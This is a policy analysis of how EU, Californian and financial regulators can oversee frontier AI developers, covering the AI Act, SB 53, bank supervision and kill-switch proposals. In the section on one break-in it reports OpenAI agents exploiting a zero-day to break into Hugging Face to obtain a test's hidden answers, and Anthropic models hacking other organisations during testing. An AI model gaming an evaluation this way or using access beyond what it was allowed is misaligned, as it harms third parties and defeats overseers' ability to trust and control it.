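The European Union and California already have laws written for frontier developers, so officials there don't have to borrow powers meant for chips or military suppliers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers are overseen by the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under California's SB 53, the state's emergency office receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law. Both laws require a lot of similar paperwork, but only the European one lets officials test a model or keep it off the market.

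### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as a biological attack or loss of control.

Under *Article 51* of the current Act, a model can enter this class in two ways. The law presumes that a model belongs if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable abilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of 60 independent scientists. A Commission guide, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains that a less advanced model might qualify because very many people use it or because of the tools built around it.

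Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A developer may argue that its model is a harmless exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, have applied since August 2025. The developer can comply by following the code of practice that Anthropic signed, or try to convince the Commission that another method is adequate.

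In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main delay is to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the maximum fines for model developers stayed the same. The delay also doesn't affect the AI Office's powers over model developers, as Christoph pointed out when the amendments were still a proposal.

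### From questions to a ban

If informal talks with a developer fail, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information. If those aren't enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets them evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it.

The Commission set out what access it can request in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), less than two weeks before its enforcement powers began. Officials can ask for a model's weights and for every level of access the company's own staff have. They can also make the company turn off logging of their activity, so that the test questions stay secret. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the past 12 months. This may be awkward because many of the best testers work with developers.

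Once an evaluation has raised a serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. *Article 93* also lets it ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding access to a model or giving misleading answers.

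The July regulation adds an emergency power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings to prevent a model from reaching the EU market. It also needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, but a company about to launch a dangerous model with weak safeguards has probably failed in its duty to reduce systemic risk.

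This comes closest to the power that critics said in April was missing, though it might not survive a legal challenge. The regulation relies on two articles that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Neither mentions emergency bans, so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the EU's legislators never granted.

Companies otherwise get more protection under EU law than Anthropic had when it received the US Commerce Department's letter in June. When the European Commission demands access, it must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. Before imposing a fine, it must present its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel the fine, but can also increase it.

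### The AI Office since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

By then the office had two serious incidents to ask about. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

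The following month, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By mid-October, the office was known to have used only the mildest of its formal powers, which is to ask questions.

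The AI Office probably has too few people to use its stronger powers often. Before August, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. They have to cover biological attacks, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation. Britain's AI Security Institute took five months just to build Zero Energy. The EU was expanding the AI Office when its powers took effect, according to Fortune (2026).

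Two months after Anthropic agreed to share Mythos with ENISA, The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

### What California requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

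A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal use of its models. With each new model, the company must publish a report on its risk assessments and any outside evaluations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for companies' plans and only required companies to explain what they did.

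SB 53 also protects some employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. Companies may not punish them or make them sign contracts that forbid such reports. An employee can sue a company that does, and may recover legal fees. These reports could give valuable information to officials, who rarely see inside a company. But the protection covers only people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

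California's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. According to the California State Senate, the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. It also lets no official order a company to change or withdraw a model.

### One break-in under both laws

Two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face in July to get the hidden answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. They used a zero-day vulnerability in another company's software to reach the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that 700 agents joined the attack.

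OpenAI apparently didn't have to report the hack to California. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The likely reason is SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. State officials evidently did not think this described OpenAI's agents.

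If the agents had injured someone, OpenAI would have had 15 days to file a report, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report can be brief. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, says it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The emergency office could share the report with the governor, legislators or federal officials, but the California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public records law. The public would get an anonymised annual summary. The office could not order OpenAI to improve its containment. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the company had failed to report or had broken its own published framework.

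A European report would go to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets the deadline for a first report at five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which should make companies less reluctant to file. The AI Office could then question OpenAI, test the models, ask for better containment and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the EU. But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

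Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act applies to the break-in. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

The Commission has at least two good arguments. First, the Act requires developers to reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale. Second, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, so the exemption may not apply to Sol if the break-in came later. The exemption might still apply to the second model if OpenAI had not released it. Officials could then investigate one model but not the other, although both took part in the same attack.

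### Who does what

The AI Office can do at least part of each of the seven jobs of oversight. California's offices mainly collect information and enforce the duty to provide it.

| Job | EU AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models are covered | Applies the threshold and can prepare a designation | The legislature set the threshold |
| Getting information | Can demand it, with fines for refusal | Emergency office receives required reports |
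| Testing | Can test models or use outside experts | No |
| Deciding on release and access | No approval needed, but the Commission can block a launch in an emergency | No |
| Stopping a model | Can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | No |
| Handling incidents and repairs | Receives reports and can seek changes from the developer | Emergency office receives reports |
| Answering for decisions | Must give reasons, and EU courts can review decisions | Attorney general must go to court for a penalty |

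Neither law creates a programme to repair the flaws that a model finds in other companies' software.

### Do these laws close the gap?

The EU now has most of the legal powers that critics said it lacked in April. It still depends heavily on developers' own assessments, because officials usually start from what a company tells them. The AI Office can test these claims itself, so the problem is mostly a shortage of staff. California's problem is the law itself, which lets each company write its own standards.

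The AI Office may also hesitate to use its strongest power, which is to withdraw a model. Most of the companies it oversees are foreign, and The Next Web notes that Europe has no industry-leading alternative to their models. A withdrawal would also stop European hospitals and banks from using the model to look for flaws, while attackers elsewhere could keep using it.

Models that stay out of Europe are a bigger problem because, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out, the Act regulates only those on the EU market. A model may easily count as being on the market, though, since the Act's definition includes supplying it for use in the EU as part of a business, even for free. Giving Mythos to a single European bank might therefore trigger the full set of duties. That would help officials get access, but it also gives a cautious developer a legal reason to leave European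 defenders out of a programme like Project Glasswing. Nobody has shown that this influenced Anthropic's choice of partners in April. Still, the EU could reduce the incentive by imposing fewer duties on developers that share a model only so that others can repair their software, while keeping its right to examine the model.

SB 53 handles unreleased models better in one respect, because it requires developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use. But the summaries don't have to arrive every three months, because the law, quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, lets a developer specify "another reasonable schedule".

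California's law also faces opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list them. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it, as some federal bills would. State officials were still applying it as of the August hearing.

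The best argument for overriding state laws is that a company selling the same model everywhere shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. That would be a serious burden if the rules conflicted, but the argument is weaker against SB 53, which mostly requires large companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the state can accept reports made under a federal incident standard instead of its own. In his order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard. If SB 53 were overridden before such a standard existed, American officials would lose one of their few legal rights to learn about models that companies use only internally.

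## What financial authorities can do through the firms they supervise

The Bank of England supervises British banks, and can make them explain how they use a model, test it, and prepare for attackers who have it too. Financial authorities in many other countries have similar powers over the firms they supervise. They can influence AI developers only indirectly, through the developers' customers that they supervise. The Bank of England, for example, has no power to make Anthropic change a model or delay its release. But financial authorities can do a good deal to limit the damage to the financial system.

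### Meetings and letters

Treasury Secretary Bessent's meeting with bank chiefs, which made other countries' officials nervous in April, took place on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bessent held it with Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted banks to know about the risks and take precautions. They summoned the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Anthropic's launch partners, couldn't attend. Some people familiar with the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign that it was about systemic risk and not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

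Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's account mentions talks with officials but describes the decision as the company's own. If Hassett was right, the government had more influence over the release than critics thought, though only because Anthropic agreed.

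A meeting like this creates no legal duty, but the Fed's examiners inspect these banks, so a chief executive who ignored the warning might have to explain why later. The bigger weakness is its limited reach. Every bank invited was large enough for regulators to consider it important to the whole financial system, so a small rural bank would have had to learn of the warning from the news.

Britain has a standing group for this purpose, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England chairs jointly with the trade body UK Finance. In May it brought financial firms together with regulators, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, according to *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), addressed to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. It then ran a webinar on reducing the risks and published guidance in June.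 The group can connect frontier model testers with those who have to defend against the models.

On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the British Treasury told firms to prepare for models whose cyber skills were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July the ECB's banking supervisors set out their expectations in a letter to the chief executives of large euro area banks, according to a statement on the Banque de France website.

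Hillier had asked Bailey which part of the British system was leading. Bailey replied that cyber resilience in finance was "inherently a shared responsibility", and a footnote named the Treasury as the lead government department. This arrangement may work well enough for guidance, but in an attack that stopped payments at several banks, people would need to know much more quickly who decides what.

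### Patching faster without breaking things

The May statement applied existing British rules on resilience to the new threat. Boards must understand the risk and pay for the work. Firms should find and fix flaws faster, keep track of the outside software they depend on, restrict access to their systems, and be able to recover quickly.

Supervisors are asking for this while the number of patches is rising steeply. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, gives two examples. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month in its products, announced 26 in May. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate. For each flaw, a bank must work out which of its systems are affected and how badly, find somebody to install the patch, test it, and deploy it without interrupting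 payments. Old software slows most of these steps.

Financial rules can slow patching further. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, points out that banks must follow set procedures for testing and approving changes. These procedures are needed because a faulty update can shut down a bank as effectively as a hacker can. But according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the time firms have to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw shrinks from weeks to hours. A ten-day testing procedure would then leave a bank open to attack while it tests the patch.

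A supervisor could allow a shorter procedure for patching the worst flaws, provided the bank can quickly undo a patch that goes wrong. That would still mean accepting more outages in exchange for fewer break-ins. The Bank of England expects errors and disruption from patching to increase no matter how the technology develops.

### Stress tests and recovery

Supervisors also test whether firms could survive an attack. In a cyber stress test, they describe a severe but plausible event, such as an attack that disables a payment system, and firms work out how they would keep essential services going. The Bank of England is adding AI to these scenarios and thinks they should now focus more on attacks that hit many firms at once or spread through shared suppliers.

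These exercises can find problems no single firm would notice. For example, ten banks might each have a sensible plan to call the same software supplier for help, but the supplier might only have enough engineers to help two of them.

The Bank is also considering whether to require stronger recovery plans for the most important systems. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls everything on clean machines cut off from the infected network. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main system is down. For example, customers might be able to pay for food but not apply for a mortgage. Both options are useful whichever model an attacker used, and even if the failure was caused by a faulty patch instead of an attack.

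Regulators can also require banks to have enough capital, or shareholders' money, to absorb such losses. Bloomberg Government reports that some capital requirements already account for the risk of cyberattacks, though banks have complained that this kind of risk is hard to measure. Capital could keep a bank solvent after an expensive attack, but it wouldn't get the payment system running again.

### Limits on how banks use AI

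The tools described so far deal with other people's use of AI. Supervisors can also restrict a bank's own use, for instance by objecting if it lets a model approve loans without adequate checks. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for supervising how banks use AI, according to *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026). The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had issued guidance on the subject in December 2024, encouraging firms to keep an inventory of their AI applications and classify them by risk.

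A common safeguard is to have a person approve what the model proposes. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that officials from the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board think it matters more that someone remains accountable overall. That seems right for systems that make thousands of decisions an hour, since a person approving them all will soon stop reading them. But accountability only helps if a bank can find out what went wrong, which may be difficult when another company owns and runs the model.

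Supervisors could use these limits to put pressure on a developer by telling banks to avoid any model whose maker refuses outside testing. A developer that wanted the banks' business might give in. But the threat would be weaker than it looks, because if the developer refused, the banks would lose a tool for finding their own flaws while everyone else, including criminals, could go on using the model.

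### When a supplier becomes critical

Banks depend heavily on a few technology companies, and a single bank is unlikely to get one of them to redesign its services. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 therefore lets officials oversee a supplier directly by designating it a critical third party. A supplier can be designated if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury generally acts on recommendations from regulators but can also designate a company without one (FCA, *Critical third parties*). It consults the company and the regulators first (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government announces first CTP designations*, 2026).

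The UK's critical third parties regime took effect in January 2025 but applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury designated subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. More designations will follow as the regime develops, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

Once the company is designated, the Bank of England and the FCA can demand information, assess how well it would withstand disruption, and direct it to make changes. If it breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly or restrict its business with financial firms.

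The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, three EU authorities, one each for banking, insurance and markets, jointly decide which of financial firms' suppliers are critical. They consider how many important financial firms depend on a supplier, what those firms use it for, and how easily they could switch to another. One of the three authorities then becomes the critical supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents, conduct investigations and inspect premises.

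A supplier that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year would owe up to €1 million a day. But the overseer can only recommend changes to the supplier's security, so even this direct oversight ultimately relies on power over the supplier's customers. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of its service or end their contracts.

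| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates a supplier | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | Three EU financial authorities jointly |
| What officials can do | Demand information, assess resilience and direct changes | Demand information, inspect and recommend changes |
| Last resort | Restrict the supplier's business with financial firms | Order financial firms to stop using the supplier |

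The EU's first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on that list or among Britain's first four. Google develops frontier models, but both regimes cover it because banks use its cloud services.

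### Should OpenAI or Anthropic be next?

There is a good case for designating at least one AI developer. In a survey by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance, 76% of responding companies used OpenAI's models. If so many firms build the same model into their work, one outage or security flaw could affect them all. Models can also become unavailable quickly, as in June, when US export restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two within hours. A designated developer would have to plan for such interruptions, and its customers would know what to expect.

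But designation would give a financial regulator only limited oversight of an AI company. The FCA says that oversight covers the services that matter to the financial system, "not the entirety of CTPs' businesses". Officials could ask whether OpenAI's service would stay available to banks during an attack, and whether hackers could use it to get at banks' data. They would have much less basis for asking whether the same model could help someone attack a hospital, and designation would not give them the power to approve a model before its release.

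A developer could also become very dangerous before banks depend on it. In April Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations. The financial system could hardly have depended on a model that so few firms had used, so the danger it posed to banks would not have justified treating Anthropic as a critical supplier.

### What regulators know about AI in finance

Regulators need to know what firms use before they can judge which suppliers are critical. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, produced with the IMF, the World Bank and other international bodies, suggests that most regulators don't collect this information systematically. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and had 628 respondents across 151 jurisdictions. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial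 services*, the respondents included 130 central banks and other financial authorities, 149 established financial firms, 203 newer financial technology companies and 146 AI vendors.

*Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (Global News, 2026) reports that only 24% of the 130 authorities collected data on how the industry was adopting AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Almost half were still exploring AI for their own use or not engaged with it at all, while financial firms were adopting it at more than twice the authorities' rate.

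The survey counts each authority once, giving a small country's central bank the same weight as the Fed, so its figures don't show that most of the world's banking is unsupervised in this respect. It also ended before Mythos, and some authorities may have changed their plans since. Still, a regulator that doesn't know which models its banks use would struggle to tell whether they all depend on the same one.

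The report recommends that regulators adopt their own AI agents to keep up with the systems they oversee. The agents could, for example, help them go through thousands of incident reports. But many authorities, especially in poorer countries, lack the necessary data and skills, as a World Bank official said at the launch. Asking firms which models they use is cheaper and would be a better first step.

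Regulators can also learn little about the threat from Mythos from data on banks' use of AI, because even a complete list of the models banks use wouldn't show which models attackers use.

### Two warnings in July

The Bank of England's July report describes three ways the next few years could go. In the best case, models' attacking skills stop improving quickly, criminals are slow to get them, and firms adapt in time. The number of unfixed flaws stays about the same, though staff are busy patching and firms depend more on a few AI companies. In the middle case, large banks defend themselves well, but attackers disrupt several of them at once by breaking into a small supplier or telecoms network that the banks share. In the worst case, criminals get powerful models quickly and the number of unfixed flaws grows sharply. Attacks could then disrupt payments and trading and damage confidence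 in the financial system.

The best case already looks less likely than it did in July. The Bank wrote at the time that success against undefended practice networks did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended real targets. The Zero Energy network had no active defenders either, but it was hardened, and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it in every run. Models' attacking skills have kept improving quickly, contrary to what the best case assumed.

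The Bank cites evidence that downloadable models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Restricted access therefore protects banks only temporarily. Bailey told Hillier that some restriction was an important part of managing the risk, though he also wanted more progress on international cooperation.

The ESRB, which Lagarde chairs as president of the ECB, went further than the Bank. Its formal warning, dated 25 June and published on 7 July, calls the new models a source of systemic risk to the EU financial system, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The accompanying report says that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists" for that risk. This claim is narrower than Lagarde's similar remark in April because it is about cyber risk to finance. The ESRB thinks a solution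 would need to involve AI developers, software companies and open-source maintainers as well as banks and officials.

The ESRB is also concerned about access. Anthropic and OpenAI first shared their best cyber models mainly with American institutions, and later included some in the EU but left out several member states. Then the US export restrictions cut off Anthropic's latest models. Washington had lifted those restrictions by the time the report came out, but the ESRB's point still holds that a European supervisor can't get a bank the best tool for finding its flaws, even if it can order the bank to find them faster.

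The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term. It argues that the new models make complex attacks much cheaper, while defenders still have to follow rules, maintain old systems and wait for suppliers. The Bank of England adds that an attacker needs to find only one missed flaw among the many a defender must fix. But Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview months before any criminal could have had an equivalent, unless it was stolen. Large banks with early access may therefore be safer than before, while smaller ones are in more danger.

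### Gold Eagle

The US Treasury has also taken on a job that involves more than banks. President Trump's June order gave it 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Joining is voluntary, and FedScoop reported that Bessent defended that approach the day after Trump signed the order.

When many organisations use similar models to search the same software for flaws, they find many of the same ones. A volunteer maintainer might get 40 reports of one bug and none of another. A clearinghouse can divide up the searching, check that reported flaws are real, decide which matter most, and help get patches to the people who need them, which could save maintainers a lot of time.

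The government launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). In its announcement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws. There still seem to be no public figures on how many it has handled or helped to fix.

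Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the government had not explained who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. In August, experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the government's promises were overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

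Banks may have reasons not to take part. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws. If a bank reports a weakness in its own systems and criminals use it before the bank can fix it, the report is evidence that the bank knew. Congress could protect firms that report flaws promptly, but the protection would have to exclude firms that report a flaw and then do nothing about it.

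A list of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for attackers. In late November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some of its systems offline after an intruder got into part of them. Bracken reports that members of a congressional committee questioned bank regulators about cyber threats on 1 December. The head of the OCC said it was looking critically at its own public websites, and a Fed official called the central bank "vigilant". Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the administration's regulators took the threat seriously enough. There is no sign that the break-in affected Gold Eagle, but companies may reasonably want to know how the Treasury protects information about their flaws before they share it.

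### Where this route ends

A criminal who downloads a model and uses it to attack a bank has no contract with the bank, and the model's developer may not have one either. Rules on suppliers therefore don't apply, and limits on how banks use AI don't help. The supervisor can only make the bank harder to break into and quicker to recover. This is valuable, but it doesn't protect targets outside the financial sector, such as hospitals.

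Banks also can't repair most of the software they run. The Bank of England acknowledges that the pace of repairs depends partly on AI developers, software companies and open-source maintainers, most of whom it doesn't regulate. It doesn't supervise the electricity and telecoms companies that banks can't operate without, either. Bailey hopes that a government bill on cyber security will strengthen those sectors.

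If OpenAI's agents had broken into a bank instead of Hugging Face in July, the bank's supervisor could have demanded a full account from the bank and made it close the security gap. The supervisor would have had no general right to question OpenAI about why the agents escaped, and it would have learned of the problem only once they had reached a firm it supervised.

Examiners would not get even that warning of biological dangers. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, banks would eventually suffer, because a pandemic can ruin borrowers. But an examiner could have read every bank's contracts and accounts beforehand and found no sign of the danger.

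## Should central banks or financial regulators oversee the models themselves?

To find out whether a model could help someone make a virus, officials have to inspect the company that made it. Bank supervisors already inspect companies, so it is reasonable to ask whether they should also inspect OpenAI or Anthropic. People who discuss this often confuse three proposals.

The mildest proposal is for financial authorities to advise whoever oversees AI. For example, the Bank of England might tell model testers which payment systems most need protection, but someone else would decide whether a model was safe to release. A much stronger proposal would put developers under a financial authority, so that the Bank could read OpenAI's internal documents and order it to make changes. A third would leave central banks as they are and give a separate AI body the powers and working methods of a bank supervisor.

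An argument for learning from bank supervisors may do little to support putting their agencies in charge of AI. For example, supervisors' long experience with companies' secrets is a good reason to copy their methods or hire some of them, but a weaker reason to give their agencies the job.

### What central bankers have asked for

Andrew Bailey has been especially outspoken. On 14 April, he said that central banks and financial regulators must quickly understand what Anthropic's new model meant, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). On 30 September, he published an essay on the Bank of England's website. The trade publication Central Banking reported it under the headline *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

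Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, and Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, both quote Bailey's essay at some length. In those passages he asks whether society should "retain the ability to intervene" and set boundaries for AI systems, and answers "unequivocally yes". He doesn't mention a kill switch, what it would turn off or who would operate it. The term could mean a way to cut the power to a data centre, a legal order to a company or a halt to trading on a stock exchange.

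He seems most worried about models that improve themselves. He wrote that, without effective ways to intervene, this resembles "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". If that is the danger, taking a product off the market would not be enough, because the loop would run on the developer's own computers, perhaps long before there was anything to sell. Whoever held the switch would therefore need authority over the company's research.

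Bailey doesn't claim that authority for the Bank. He wants to start with rigorous testing before and after a model's release, and thinks formal regulation is "not, in my view, the right place to start". He suggests that regulators could, over time, turn test results into standards for the financial system. Such a standard might limit which models banks could use for payments, for instance, but it would bind the banks, not the developer. In his July *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026), he credited the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre with putting Britain in a good position. He described the Bank's own job as making banks prove they can cope with attacks. His August letter to the G20 also dealt with the resilience of financial institutions and their technology suppliers, according to The National (2026).

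Starting with testing is a problem because a test doesn't give anybody the power to intervene. In the same month as Bailey's essay, Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and the institute could not require it to.

Sarah Breeden, Bailey's deputy, described a switch much more precisely in her June speech, asking whether financial markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers. In the United States, they normally pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. Breeden worries that AI agents at many firms might react to the same event in the same way and all sell at once. The Bank is running experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which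 serves central banks, to see which features of an agent's design lead to this herding.

Breeden's switch would stop trades but leave the models running, so others, from hospitals to hackers, could keep using them. The switch would probably have to work automatically. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that market events that used to take days can now happen in minutes, which leaves officials almost no time to act. The danger is not yet pressing, since Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly.

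Breeden wanted central banks to get information about the models themselves from the testing done by AI security institutes. According to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*, she had touched on a bolder idea in 2024, when she spoke about AI model providers and the "regulatory perimeter", the line between companies that financial regulators oversee and those they don't. She did not ask for any power over developers in her June speech.

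In November Cornelia Holthausen of the ECB said that rapid advances in technology pose multiple risks to financial stability, as Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reports. Those risks give central banks a reason to pay attention, but they don't settle who should oversee the models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, concluded from Mythos in May that supervisory approaches had to keep up with the technology, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*, but she was talking about how banks use AI.

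None of these officials asked in those remarks to supervise an AI developer. The closest thing to such a request may be a plan that the Bank of England and the British government were considering in April. The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* (2026) describes a common set of tests for general-purpose models that banks use. Each bank now has to assess a model itself, even if dozens of others have bought the same one. A shared test would save them work and give the testers some influence, because a developer whose model failed might lose many customers at once. But the test would presumably measure whether a model is reliable enough for a bank to use, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into banks.

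### New York's choice

New York has gone further and given a financial regulator a role in overseeing frontier developers. From 1 January 2027, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The department supervises banks and insurers but is not a central bank.

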